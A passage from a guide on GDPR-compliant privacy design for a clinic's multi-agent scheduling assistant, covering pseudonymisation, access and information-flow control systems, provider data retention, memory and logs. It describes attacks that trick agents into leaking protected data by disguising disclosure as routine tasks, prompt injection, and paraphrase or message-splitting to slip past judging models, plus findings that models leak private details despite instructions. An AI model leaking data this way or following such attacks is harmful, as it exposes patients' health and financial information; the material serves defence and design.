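These guidelines are a draft, on which the EDPB accepted comments until 30 October 2026. Lawyers have noticed a tension with the judgment. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* calls the rule striking because the SRB case involved sharing data with a processor, although the Court could not take that into account. So no court has settled the matter, but the EDPB's reasoning is the better guide for the clinic, since a processor's role is to handle someone else's personal data.

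The EDPB's older guidelines on pseudonymisation, from January 2025, also treat pseudonymised data as personal if someone could link it to a person with additional information, according to SCL's *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines and provides guidance on cooperation with competition authorities* (2025). Those guidelines predate the judgment, and the EDPB was still revising them in February 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation*. Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) notes that the Digital Omnibus proposed a narrower definition of personal data, drawing on the judgment, and that the EDPB opposed this definition.

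For now, the clinic still needs an Article 28 contract with its provider, a lawful basis for any transfer abroad, and a privacy notice that names the provider. Masking is worthwhile anyway, because Article 32 lists pseudonymisation among the appropriate security measures and a breach at the provider does much less harm if the stolen prompts contain no names or account numbers.

### Why free text still identifies people

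Even a recipient independent of the clinic could often identify patients from masked text, because people can be recognised without their names. The EDPB gives the example of a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person does both.

Suppose a patient writes, "I can't do the 14th, I drive the school bus in Valdeolmos and there's nobody to cover." The detector removes the village if it recognises the name. If it misses the name, one web search would probably identify the driver. The EDPB counts a web search among the means of identification. It also warns that longer records are more likely to be unique, which matters here because an assistant's context gets longer with every call.

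The substitutes can also make people identifiable. In another of the EDPB's examples, websites send an advertising company a pseudonym for each visitor instead of a name. The visitors are still identifiable to the company because it can follow each one from site to site and choose adverts accordingly. Similarly, if Ana Ruiz is "Patient 4471" in every request for a year, the provider can collect a year of her appointments under that label. The clinic should use the same substitute throughout one request, so that the agents can work, and a new one for the next request.

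The clinic cannot rely on the provider's promise not to identify patients. Under the draft guidelines, a contractual ban is not equivalent to a legal one and can only supplement technical measures. The EDPB also cautions against arguing that a recipient has no motive to identify anyone, because motives change and people are sometimes identified by accident.

The most effective remedy is to collect less free text. If the assistant offers a calendar for choosing a new date and a button for the travel claim, most patients will never write about their treatment or their job. The models then need to read only messages from patients with unusual requests. The clinic's privacy notice should describe those messages as pseudonymised, since the EDPB tells controllers not to call data "anonymous" or "de-identified" while people remain identifiable.

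## Enforcing rules on which agent may receive what

The clinic's table of allowed fields has no effect until something enforces it. Masking enforces part of it, but only for values that a detector recognises, and the agents still read whatever patients type. The easiest next step is to write the rules into each agent's instructions. That helps, but a model can identify a fact as private and still pass it on.

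### What instructions achieve

*Privacy in Action* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model that recognizes private information also protects it, using 493 tasks such as answering an email from notes that contain a private fact. When asked directly about the private information, the model classified it as sensitive 98.0% of the time. When doing the tasks, it disclosed private details in 33.1% of cases, even though its instructions told it to be discreet. The reasoning it wrote before acting rarely mentioned privacy and focused on finishing the task.

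PrivacyChecker is a prompt that tells the model to list every flow of information in the task by the five parameters of contextual integrity, judge whether each flow is appropriate and give a short reason, and leave out or generalise whatever it judges inappropriate. The leak rate fell from 33.1% to 8.3% for GPT-4o and from 36.1% to 7.3% for DeepSeek-R1, but only from 39.8% to 24.2% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Answers became slightly less helpful. Making the model write its judgements down mattered a great deal for weaker models. Without that step, Qwen3-14B leaked in 30.6% of cases instead of 15.9%.

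The researchers read all 36 leaks that remained with DeepSeek-R1. In 18, the model had wrongly judged the disclosure acceptable. In 11, it had judged correctly but disclosed the information anyway, which was the original problem. PrivacyChecker was also less effective on longer tasks. In a live test with two agents, OpenAI's o3 leaked in 6.7% of cases when the task involved two tools and in 16.7% when it involved three. *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for applications with several users, applies the same check to each agent's message before it is sent.

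Another approach divides the judgement among several agents. Li, Sun and colleagues, in *1-2-3 Check*, used one agent to extract the events from a meeting transcript, a second to sort them into private and public, and a third to write the summary. In their test, the participants discuss a secret about a colleague who joins the meeting later. The summary must omit the secret and keep everything else. These are the results for GPT-4o:

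| Arrangement | Secret leaked | Public information missing | Either fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 23.0% | 12.0% | 26.3% |
| One agent, reasoning step by step | 2.0% | 32.5% | 34.0% |
| Three agents, writer sees private items marked as private | 5.0% | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| The same, but the writer cannot see the transcript | 8.5% | 10.0% | 17.5% |
| Three agents, writer gets only "public" items and no transcript | 15.0% | 8.5% | 23.0% |

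The three-agent arrangements made fewer mistakes overall, although the lowest leak rate came from a single agent that reasoned step by step and left out a lot of harmless information. In the last row, the writer never saw the transcript, so every leak happened because the checking agent had passed a secret on as public. Cutting off the writer's access therefore protects secrets only as well as the checker separates private from public information.

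This method also creates a privacy risk, because the extracting and checking agents both need to read the sensitive text. At the clinic, the model provider would receive more copies of each patient's message. Li and colleagues add that someone has to write the checker's rules by hand for each field, such as medicine or law.

Instructions do much worse against someone who is trying to get around them. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, attacked an elaborate prompt that told an agent to verify who was asking, request consent from the person concerned and wait for the answer. Older attacks had extracted 2% to 3% of the protected items from it. The new ones extracted 44% to 76%, without any hidden instructions, by making the disclosure look like ordinary work:

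- The attacker asks the agent to fill in its part of a shared page.
- The attacker sends a list of true and false entries and asks the agent to delete the false ones, so that the remaining entries are the secret.
- The attacker asks for a one-word reply by email, while a shared page asks for the details.

A stranger claiming to be a physiotherapist could send the clinic's assistant five possible treatments and ask it to cross out those that don't apply. The prompt's rules begin with "when a request for information is received", and the model doesn't treat the deletion task as one. PrivacyChecker has the same weakness. On real Gmail and Notion accounts, asking for deletions still extracted 34.7% of the protected items when PrivacyChecker was in use.

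### Access control on tools

Access control uses ordinary code, rather than the model, to check before each tool call whether the agent may make it. Under role-based access control, permissions come with a role, so any agent with the role "claims" may read bank account numbers. Attribute-based access control also considers properties of the request, so the clinic could let the claims agent read the number only for the patient whose request is open, and only while a claim is in progress.

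*AgentGuard* (2026) is an attribute-based system that a developer can add to an existing agent with about ten lines of code. A client program then reports every tool call to a server, which checks it with fixed rules, a language model or a person, and the client permits or denies the call. The agent's own model should not make this decision because, according to Lahjouji and Colaco, even strong models handle conflicting permissions badly.

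*AC4A* (2026) calls access control an essential base for other defences but says it cannot stop every attack alone. The paper applies the same set of permissions to agents that use programming interfaces and agents that use a browser.

Access control decides who may read a value but not where the value goes next. Suppose the claims agent reads Ana Ruiz's bank account number, which the rules allow, and quotes it in its report to the coordinator. No check runs, because sending a report is not a request to read the bank record. The coordinator can then repeat the number to the scheduling agent, which has no right to it, and the scheduling agent can put it in the notes of a booking. The calendar company then has the number, although no agent broke a rule.

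Rules about tool calls can also miss what the calls contain. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) labels each tool with attributes such as its action and sensitivity, but ignores the values an agent passes to the tool because an attacker may have influenced them. This makes the rules harder to manipulate, but they cannot distinguish a booking that contains a phone number from one that contains a diagnosis. *A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems* (2025) argues that a yes-or-no decision is too narrow for agents and that control should cover the whole flow of information, up to the response.

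### Information-flow control, step by step

Information-flow control does this by attaching the rule to the data. Each value carries a label that lists who may receive it, and the label stays with the value wherever it goes. To show the mechanism, suppose the clinic's agents still handle the fields themselves, as in the original allowed sets:

| Value | Permitted readers, besides the patient |
|---|---|
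| Name, appointment time | Coordinator, scheduling agent, claims agent, calendar company, insurer |
| Phone | Scheduling agent, calendar company |
| National ID number, bank account number | Claims agent, insurer |
| The patient's own message | Coordinator |

The model provider belongs in every row for as long as it runs all three agents. The clinic's code then does three things.

1. It labels data on arrival. When the code loads a field or a tool returns a result, it attaches the set of permitted readers.
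2. It combines labels. A text made from several values may go only to readers who are allowed to have all of them.
3. It checks the recipient before each send, and blocks the send if the recipient is not in the set.

In symbols, if *R*(*v*) is the set of permitted readers of a value *v*, then a text made from *v*₁, …, *v*ₙ has the set

*R*(text) = *R*(*v*₁) ∩ *R*(*v*₂) ∩ … ∩ *R*(*v*ₙ)

and the code sends it to a recipient *r* only if *r* is in *R*(text). A booking with the name, phone number and appointment time may go to the scheduling agent and the calendar company. The same text may not go to the insurer, because the insurer is missing from the phone number's set. A text with both the phone number and the bank account number may go only to the patient, since the two sets have nobody else in common.

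Suppose Ana Ruiz writes, "I can't come on the 14th, the chemotherapy has left me too weak." Her message enters the coordinator's context with a label that allows only the coordinator and the patient to receive it. The coordinator then writes to the scheduling agent, "Move Ana Ruiz to the following week." That instruction is harmless, but the code can't determine which parts of the context influenced the model's wording. It therefore treats all of them as having done so and gives the instruction the narrowest label in the context. As a result, it blocks the instruction and everything else the coordinator sends in this run except replies to the patient, which protects Ruiz's health information but prevents the assistant from rescheduling her appointment.

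The solution is to keep the message out of the coordinator's context and add a trusted step that releases only approved fields. A separate model, with no tools and no way to message other agents, reads the message and fills in a form:

- Request: move, cancel, claim or other.
- Preferred week: a number from 1 to 8.

Ordinary code checks that both answers are on the list, then labels the completed form so that the scheduling agent may also receive it. Only the form enters the coordinator's context. The form can be filled in only 4 × 8 = 32 ways, so it carries at most five bits, and none of the possible answers mentions an illness. If the answer is "other", a receptionist reads the message.

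Specialists call such a step declassification, and the clinic can still make a mistake here. The form is safe because of the fields it contains, and its small size alone would not make it safe. A third field called "reason", with "side effects of treatment" among the options, would add only a bit or two of data but reveal the most sensitive fact in the message.

### FIDES: checks in code around one agent

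*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) describes a system of this kind called FIDES. Its labels record whether data comes from a trusted source as well as who may read it. When a tool returns data that would make the context's label more restrictive, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the name to another tool, as in "send variable 3 to Ana", without reading the contents. If it needs information about the contents, it can ask an isolated model for a yes-or-no answer or a choice from a list. Ordinary code checks the labels before every tool call.

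The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. The benchmark also has 36 goals for an attacker who hides instructions in the data. The table gives the results with GPT-4o. The completion rates are averages calculated from the paper's results for the four environments, measured without attacks.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
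|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no label checks | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent, label checks | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES, no label checks | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES, label checks | 0 | 50% |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same checks. Compared with the unprotected agent, FIDES with label checks completed about 40% fewer tasks (a drop of 34 points). With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent under these checks grew to 16 points, mainly because o1 understood better how to use the variables. Some of the failures were intended. For example, many banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the checks forbid.

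The zeros in the table are partly due to the set-up. The researchers marked every data field used in the benchmark's attacks as untrusted, but a real organisation doesn't know beforehand which fields an attacker will choose. The test also measured resistance to hidden instructions, and FIDES hid data only when it was untrusted, not when it was confidential. The results are therefore only weak evidence of how often FIDES would stop an agent from oversharing during ordinary work.

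FIDES controls where data goes, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. If the clinic's assistant books three-hour slots only for chemotherapy patients, the calendar company can identify those patients even though the bookings contain no forbidden value. Costa and colleagues accept this because preventing it would mean banning almost every outside action after the agent reads anything confidential. FIDES also checks tool calls but not model calls, because it assumes that no adversary sees model calls. A clinic that rents its model should run the same check before each model call.

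### FlowSeal: a model judges the release

Shim and colleagues propose a different design, FlowSeal, for an agent that answers other people's requests. A clinic, for example, would register each protected record with its owner and the people who may receive it. Code then intercepts the agent's every attempt to write or share something. It delivers the content to recipients the owner has approved and sends nothing to known attackers. For everyone else, a separate language model compares the proposed text with the protected records and answers "safe" or "blocked". The agent cannot skip this check, and the model never sees the conversation, so an attacker cannot use the conversation to manipulate it.

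The researchers ran 105 scenarios three times each. The table shows the share of protected items that leaked:

| Attack | Elaborate privacy prompt | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in a shared page | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Delete the false entries | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Ask in one channel, disclose in another | 43.8% | 2.2% |

On harmless requests, FlowSeal completed 72.4% of tasks, compared with 44.7% for the elaborate prompt and 75.9% for the most useful of the five prompt-based defences. It cost about two cents more per run and took 37% longer than an agent without a defence. In the test on live accounts, PrivacyChecker let through 34.7% of the items and FlowSeal let through none, but the test counted only facts that appeared word for word.

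The interception code provides most of the protection. When the researchers removed it and left the rest, 28.4% of the items leaked in the shared-page attack. Most of the usefulness comes from the model that judges the text. When they replaced that model with a rule that blocks every unapproved recipient, leakage stayed at 1.3%, but the agent didn't complete any harmless tasks.

FlowSeal also blocks or discourages too much legitimate sharing. In a test where the person concerned was willing to consent and disclosure was the correct result, agents with FlowSeal shared 32.7% of the items, compared with 61% to 86% for agents with the four prompt-based defences. This was partly because the FlowSeal agents asked for consent less often. At the clinic, some travel claims might therefore never reach the insurer.

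Ordinary code checks the labels in FIDES, so Shim and colleagues are wrong to dismiss it for relying on its language model to do all the enforcement. They also did not test it. FIDES concentrates on attackers who use hidden instructions, which FlowSeal leaves to other defences.

### Maris: rules for a whole group of agents

FIDES and FlowSeal each protect a single agent, while *Maris* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2025) is designed for groups of agents and to support GDPR principles such as minimisation, purpose limitation and consent.

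Maris first replaces free text between agents with structured messages. A language model reads the agents' instructions and proposes a set of message types, each with named fields, such as a "patient query result" with a task number, a list of patients and a count. The developer can edit these types. Agents may then send only messages of these types, and an agent that produces anything else gets an error message and has to try again.

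The developer then writes a policy for these messages and for tool calls. Each rule has a name, a formula, and an action: block the message, mask certain fields, or let it through with a warning. The formulas use metric first-order temporal logic, a formal language that can refer to past events and to how long ago they happened. The clinic might write this rule:

```
name: claim_needs_confirmation
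formula: submit_claim(agent, patient, date, fare) IMPLIES
         ONCE[0,600] patient_confirmed(patient, date, fare)
action: block
```

The rule lets an agent submit a claim only if the patient confirmed the same date and fare within the last 600 seconds. Code enforces this confirmation even if malicious instructions in a receipt have taken over the coordinator. A second rule could mask the phone number in any message to the claims agent.

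Maris hooks into the parts of a framework that deliver messages, so the developer doesn't have to rewrite the application's logic. Cui and colleagues built versions for AG2 (formerly AutoGen), LangGraph and the A2A protocol. In an AG2 group chat, every agent normally receives every message. Maris splits each message into one event per recipient, so the agent that sends text messages can receive a complete patient list while the supervisor receives the same list with names and phone numbers masked. Maris also checks tool calls before they run. To share a tool's result, an agent has to use one of the approved message types, and Maris applies the rules again.

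Cui and colleagues call this formally verifiable enforcement. An existing program called MonPoly adds the proposed action to the log of past actions and checks whether the extended log violates a formula. This verifies that the recorded actions comply with the written rules, but not that the rules express what the GDPR requires or that a field contains what its name suggests. For example, if the coordinator writes "weak after chemotherapy" in a free-text field called "notes", a rule about the field "diagnosis" won't apply. Maris's rules also belong to message types and fields, so they don't follow a value into a new message type that nobody wrote a rule for, whereas the labels in FIDES would.

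The researchers tested three applications on 20 tasks each, using GPT-4o-mini. In a hospital application, one agent chose which patients to contact, another searched the records and a third wrote text messages. Without Maris, an agent that did not need patients' names and phone numbers received them in 80% of the tasks. In a travel application, the hotel agent received passport details in every task. With Maris, both rates were 0%, whether the compromised agent only listened or asked for the data. The agents still completed all their tasks. Maris also caught every violation of rules about time and consent, such as using supplier data after the supplier had withdrawn permission.

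The checks took about 0.8 seconds per request on average according to the paper's table, or 0.9 according to its text. Requests took 1.1 seconds longer overall, mostly because the agents needed longer instructions. The slowdown ranged from 1.1% to 9.3% and was greatest in the travel application, which needed 61 checks per request.

These are good results, but the researchers wrote the rules for the same leaks they tested. They say Maris covers data sent to model providers, but none of the five requirements in the test concerned such data. The clinic could expect similar protection for the flows it has thought of. It would find the others by sending its invented patient through the system again.

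### Who writes the rules

All three systems depend on correct labels or rules, as did the results for the RECONS masking system. Costa and colleagues assume that the labels exist or that software can infer them, for example by treating an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers. FlowSeal can take labels from document permissions and contact lists. Language models can help draft the rules. In Maris's test, GPT-4o translated two plain-language requirements into formulas ten times each. All 20 formulas were valid and caught the violations, but one had missing quotation marks and would have blocked legitimate work. Two requirements are too few to show that a model could write a whole policy, and a lawyer who can't read temporal logic couldn't check the formulas.

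The clinic is in a better position than most because its table of allowed sets and its data map already show who needs which field, and both are short enough for a nurse and an administrator to review. A company that gives one general assistant access to every mailbox and folder would have to label documents whose sensitivity nobody has assessed.

### Lost tasks

The loss of about 40% of completed tasks in the FIDES test is the strongest argument against strict label checks. The loss is probably smaller today, since GPT-4o dates from 2024 and o1 already did better, but it also depends on the kind of task. Costa and colleagues distinguish tasks an agent can plan without reading the data from tasks whose steps depend on what the data says. Moving an appointment is close to the first kind, because the tool calls are the same for every patient. "Read my email and deal with whatever is in it"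 is the second kind, and label checks will always obstruct it.

Making the labels less restrictive can also reduce the number of lost tasks. Costa and colleagues describe identifying which parts of the context influenced the model's answer, then generating the answer again from those parts alone and giving it their label, which permits more recipients. This allows more messages through but requires extra model calls. At the clinic, the form needs fewer model calls and is easier to check.

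### Paraphrase

A model can reword a secret so that software no longer recognises it. Rewording does not defeat labels that cover the whole context, because anything the model writes after reading the secret inherits the restriction, but it can get past software that judges the content itself. Shim and colleagues name paraphrase as the main reason FlowSeal's judging model fails, particularly when a sensitive value sits inside a longer sentence. They also warn that an attacker might split one fact over several messages that each look harmless. In Maris, rewording is a risk mainly in the free-text fields.

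The clinic can therefore judge content only where it has no alternative, such as in the reply to a patient who typed something unusual. For messages between agents, it can use forms without free text and have code check each recipient against the label.

### Leaks that build up over several messages

Lahjouji and Colaco matched nine kinds of protection, including access control, masking and audits, to the kinds of leak each one addresses. Only information-flow control covered both the leaks that arise from combining several steps and the inferences that build up across sessions. They conclude that a builder who can adopt just one advanced mechanism should choose information-flow control, though they rate it as still emerging. Their conclusion is based on a reading of the literature, not an experiment.

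The finding is right about secrets that an agent infers. In the earlier example of the expense report that revealed a job search, the assistant had combined a bank statement, a calendar, contacts and a search history. If the search history were labelled as readable only by the user, the report would inherit that label, and the code would block it from reaching the manager without a filter having to recognise what the report implied.

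Labels protect much less when the recipient combines the information itself. The insurer is allowed to receive every field in Ana Ruiz's three travel claims, so each claim passes the check, but the three-week intervals between them still suggest chemotherapy. Preventing this inference requires a rule that takes earlier disclosures into account, which Maris's formulas can express. For example, the clinic could block a second claim within 30 days until the patient has seen a notice that a series of claims can reveal the treatment. Such a rule works only for inferences that someone at the clinic has foreseen.

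## Limiting what model providers, memory and logs keep

Allowed sets, masking and label checks limit what data each recipient gets. The GDPR's storage limitation principle covers how long recipients may keep it. The clinic's model provider, agent memory and logs all store data where patients can't see it. The provider receives the most data, so this section covers it first.

### What the main providers keep

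Model companies set different terms for their consumer apps and their business interfaces. As of late 2026, five companies say they do not train models on the prompts of paying business customers unless the customer agrees: OpenAI, Anthropic (*API and data retention*), Google Cloud (*Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*), Microsoft (for the models it hosts itself) and Mistral (*Zero data retention*; *Privacy Policy*, 2025).

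| Provider | Keeps by default | Zero retention | Hosted agent services |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Prompts and answers for up to 30 days to detect abuse; its Responses API also stores answers for at least 30 days | On approval | Agents API: until the customer deletes the data |
| Anthropic | Nothing or up to 30 days, depending on which of its pages applies; 30 days for its newest models | By agreement, but not for the newest models | Managed Agents: transcripts until the customer deletes them |
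| Google Cloud | Cached data for up to 24 hours; for some customers, prompts to detect abuse | The customer turns off each feature that stores data | Deep Research agent: 7 days |
| Microsoft | Samples of flagged prompts and answers, for human review | On approval, for abuse monitoring | Message history until the customer deletes it |
| Mistral | Prompts and answers for 30 days | On approval, if the customer gives a legitimate reason | Agents API: until the account closes |

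Two Anthropic pages disagree about retention. According to the technical documentation, the company keeps no conversation content by default for older models, but *How long do you store my organization’s data?* promises deletion within 30 days. Mistral's policy does not cover personal data that a business customer processes, so its 30-day period does not bind Mistral towards the clinic. With either provider, the clinic should get the retention period written into its contract.

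Zero retention has exceptions too. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, the programs that check for misuse, even for customers with zero retention. If a classifier flags a conversation, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years. A request to move an appointment is unlikely to be flagged, but a patient's question about how much of a drug is toxic might be.

The last column of the table matters most for multi-agent applications. Zero retention covers stateless calls, which need no stored data after the provider has answered. A hosted agent service has to store the session, so zero retention doesn't cover it at OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral. Anthropic doesn't block such features for customers with zero retention, so a developer who switches to Managed Agents to save work starts storing transcripts without seeing an error. The clinic can avoid this by running the agent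 loop in its own code, sending only stateless calls, and blocking all the provider's other addresses.

Zero data retention does not cover Anthropic's MCP connector, which lets Anthropic's servers call tool servers directly. OpenAI warns that tool servers keep data under their own policies. If the clinic's own code calls the tools, the provider at least stores no record of the connection.

### Why the newest models come with conditions

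Anthropic introduced mandatory 30-day retention with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It has since extended the requirement to later models, the latest designated on 9 November, according to its *Covered Models*. Anthropic says in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that it requires retention because serious misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, so software that checks each request and then discards it will miss the pattern.

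OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) accepts that argument but proposes to keep zero retention. Under its Private Safety Processing, the customer holds the prompts, automated systems search them for patterns, and OpenAI's staff learn only what type of problem the systems find. Anthropic is now introducing a similar option that keeps the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account, although Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) had presented the two companies as opposites.

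The zero-retention offers have limits that could affect the clinic. OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from specific customers for particular models after written notice. Anthropic offers eligible customers temporary zero retention on the Fable models for "their own internal business applications", and an assistant for patients may not count as internal. If the clinic stored the monitoring data itself, it would have another archive of patients' messages to protect and erase.

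Terms can also change within months, depending on where the customer buys the model. In June, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers who used the model through Amazon's cloud had to let Anthropic keep their prompts for 30 days and have people review them. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, now labels that data-sharing mode as legacy. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon now keeps the data itself, so a data map from July would wrongly name Anthropic as the company holding it. Customers eligible for Anthropic's new programme get zero retention, but only until 31 December 2026.

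The clinic doesn't need a frontier model to move appointments. An older or smaller model under a zero-retention contract is the better choice.

### What the clinic can check

Most providers let a customer see whether a setting is on:

- Microsoft shows an attribute called "ContentLogging" with the value "false" once it has turned off storage for abuse monitoring.
- Google Cloud returns the caching setting in reply to a command, and another command turns caching off.
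- OpenAI and Mistral display approved settings in their administration pages.
- Anthropic refuses requests to Claude Fable 5 from an organisation without 30-day retention, so an error in reply to a harmless test request suggests that retention is off.

These checks confirm a setting, but they don't let the clinic inspect the provider's disks. The clinic could put its invented patient in a prompt and try to retrieve the stored response, but AWS warns that some models may keep data for safety review that the customer cannot retrieve. For what it cannot check itself, the clinic depends on the contract, independent audit reports and its right to audit under Article 28. It should save a dated copy of each setting in the evidence column of its data map.

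Data location is easier to control. OpenAI can store and process prompts in Europe, but only for customers with zero retention or another approved retention control, and it charges 10% more for this on recent models. Account and usage data may still leave the region.

### Hiding the data from the provider

Even with zero retention, the provider reads every prompt while it answers. Four technical alternatives reduce what it can read.

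| Option | What an outside provider can read | What the clinic has to trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model on the clinic's servers | Nothing | Its own administrators and security | Hardware, maintenance, often a weaker model |
| Small local model first, large remote model second | Whatever the local model passes on | The local model's judgement about what to leave out | Two models to test |
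| Hardware enclave | Nothing, if the hardware and software work as designed | The chip maker and the code inside the enclave | Fewer models to choose from, some loss of speed |
| Computation on encrypted data | Nothing | The mathematics and its implementation | Far too slow for a large language model |

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. If the clinic runs one on its own server, no outside model provider receives the data, so there is no provider contract, transfer abroad or 30-day retention by the provider. But the clinic then has to secure a server that handles all the data, and a badly maintained server could be worse than a well-run commercial service.

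In the second option, a small model on the clinic's server reads the raw message and passes on only what the large remote model needs. The form from the information-flow example works this way if the model that fills it in runs locally. The AEPD also suggests using small models together with fixed patterns to filter what agents exchange. At the clinic, the remote model would have almost nothing left to do, and the clinic can drop it if tests show that the small model reads dates reliably.

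A hardware enclave is a part of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts, so that even the server's operator cannot read it. Using one to process data is called confidential computing. Before sending anything, the clinic's code requests a signed fingerprint of the enclave's software from the processor and compares it with the fingerprint of a version that experts have inspected. If they match, the code encrypts the prompt with a key that only that software can use. This check lets the clinic rely less on a contract. The protection fails if the inspected software writes prompts to a log, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract data from enclaves.

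Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with data it cannot decrypt, such as adding up encrypted salaries and returning an encrypted total. This typically takes thousands of times longer than the same calculation on unencrypted data, so it suits small calculations better than running a language model.

None of these options hides anything from the calendar company or the insurer, and none stops one agent from telling another too much.

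### AgentCrypt: agents that carry what they cannot read

Encryption can also protect data from the agents themselves. In *AgentCrypt*, Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues (2025) present a three-level framework for this. They argue that a model's behaviour is too unpredictable to be part of a security system, so protection has to hold whatever the model does.

At Level 1, agents exchange plain text. At Level 2, each database cell has a rule about who may read it, and the tool that fetches a cell encrypts it before any agent receives it. The tool uses identity-based encryption, in which an ordinary string, such as a role name, serves as the public key. A key server gives the matching private key only to people with that role.

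In the researchers' example, an agent is supposed to tell a manager, Alice, the salary of an employee named Aron, but it fetches the record of another employee, Aaron. Because the tool has encrypted Aaron's salary for Aaron's manager, Alice receives text she cannot decrypt instead of the correct answer, and no salary leaks.

At Level 3, an agent may also calculate with private data. Separate code then encrypts the result so that only people allowed to read all the inputs can open it. Information-flow control combines labels by the same rule. Suppose Alice may see her own salary and Bob's but not Charlie's, and asks for her own salary if Charlie earns more than 100,000 and for Bob's if not. Which salary she received would tell her whether Charlie earns more than 100,000, so she cannot open the result. Approved tools can loosen the rule for results such as averages.

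Karthikeyan and colleagues generated 914 scenarios, including impersonation and prompt injection. The agents reasoned correctly in at least 84% of them. Privacy held in all 914 because the encryption doesn't depend on the model, so the test mainly confirms that the code works. The protection covers only data that somebody has tagged, which excludes Ana Ruiz's typed remark about chemotherapy. Without the optional homomorphic encryption, Level 3 lets both the agent that does the calculation and the company that runs its model read the raw values.

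AgentCrypt does little for the clinic as long as the clinic's own code can put the bank account number directly into the claim. It would help more if claims went through a broker's agents, which could carry the encrypted number to the insurer without reading it.

### EPEAgents: a privacy agent on a trusted server

Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Enhancing Paradigms within Federated Multi-Agent Systems*, give the job of filtering to another agent. They call a system federated if its agents cooperate without directly sharing confidential information. Their design, EPEAgents, works as follows:

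1. Each working agent sends a description of its role to a privacy agent on a trusted server.
2. The privacy agent, which holds the complete user profile, sends each agent only the fields that match its role.
3. The agents' intermediate answers also go through the privacy agent, which filters them before the next agent sees them.
4. If an agent needs a field that its role did not suggest, such as a home address for a medicine delivery, a trusted third party asks the user for permission.

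One study tested three working agents and one privacy agent on financial and medical questions about 25 synthetic profiles of 11 fields each. It reports privacy protection of up to 97.62% with little effect on performance. Even the best result leaves about one failure in 42, and the models tested, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, are old.

The design moves the privacy problem to the server, which holds everyone's full profile and all the agents' memories. If the privacy agent runs on a rented model, the provider receives everything the filtering was supposed to hold back. The matching also relies on each agent's description of itself, so a compromised agent could describe a role that needs more data. The clinic can do better with ordinary code, because its table already lists who may have which field. A privacy agent makes more sense where roles change too often for anyone to maintain such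 a table.

The permission request in the fourth step is worth copying because it leaves the decision to the person the data belongs to. It resembles the clinic's confirmation screen.

### Dividing memory

The AEPD groups an agent's short-term and long-term memory together as working memory, as distinct from logs, and suggests dividing it into four layers:

| Layer | At the clinic | Personal data? |
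|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Opening hours, holidays | No |
| Process | "The insurer wants a doctor's letter for taxi claims" | No |
| Case | The date and fare of one claim | Yes, readable only during that claim |
| User | "Prefers mornings" | Yes, readable only in that patient's sessions |

Designs range from one store for everything, where the agent decides what to use, to a separate store for each process, case and user. A single store is easier to build, but it can reveal one patient's data in another patient's case even without an attacker.

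Suppose the assistant saves a note about Ana Ruiz's taxi claim: "Ana Ruiz, taxi on 21 May, too weak after infusion, insurer refused, paid after doctor's letter." Three months later, another patient complains that the insurer has refused a taxi claim. The claims agent searches the shared memory for similar cases, finds the note and replies, "Another patient who took a taxi after an infusion on 21 May was paid after sending a doctor's letter." Someone who sat beside Ruiz in the waiting room that day could identify her from this reply. Even if the agent leaves out the identifying details, the note has already entered the context of the other patient's conversation, and from there it may reach the model provider and the logs.

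The clinic needs to keep only the lesson from this case, and should store it in the process layer without a name, date or treatment. A person should approve each new entry in that layer, because a model asked to generalise may leave in an identifying detail.

The clinic's code should add the patient's reference to every memory search, so that the agent cannot search anyone else's entries. Instructing the agent to ignore other patients' entries is a much weaker safeguard. The AEPD similarly distinguishes turning memory off from prompting the agent to disregard what the system has stored. It also recommends disabling memory for risky subtasks and setting expiry dates for entries that nobody uses.

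Patients should be able to see their own entries. In October 2026 the AEPD advised users of AI agents to review the agents' memory and history, according to Europa Press' *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (2026). The clinic could give patients a page that lists what the assistant has stored about them, with a delete button beside each entry.

### Logs that prove compliance

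Logs kept to prove compliance can become a second patient database, usually with weaker access rules than the first. To avoid this, the AEPD recommends that a component serving several processes, such as the language model, record only the source and type of each request. Each process then keeps its own log of what it needs, under the controller's rules.

The clinic's traces already follow this rule, as does its disclosure log, which records which fields went to whom. The remaining step is zero retention at the provider.

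The disclosure log still shows that somebody is a patient at an oncology clinic, so the clinic should store the key to the patient references separately and let only a few people read the log. How long to keep the log is a matter of judgement, but three years is a defensible limit because Spain's data protection act, *Organic Law 3/2018*, sets a three-year limitation period for the most serious infringements.

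Developers can reproduce most faults with the invented patient, so they don't need real patients' text to find them. For other faults, the clinic can record the full text for a single patient who has explicitly agreed, and delete it once the fault is fixed.

### Ana Ruiz asks for erasure

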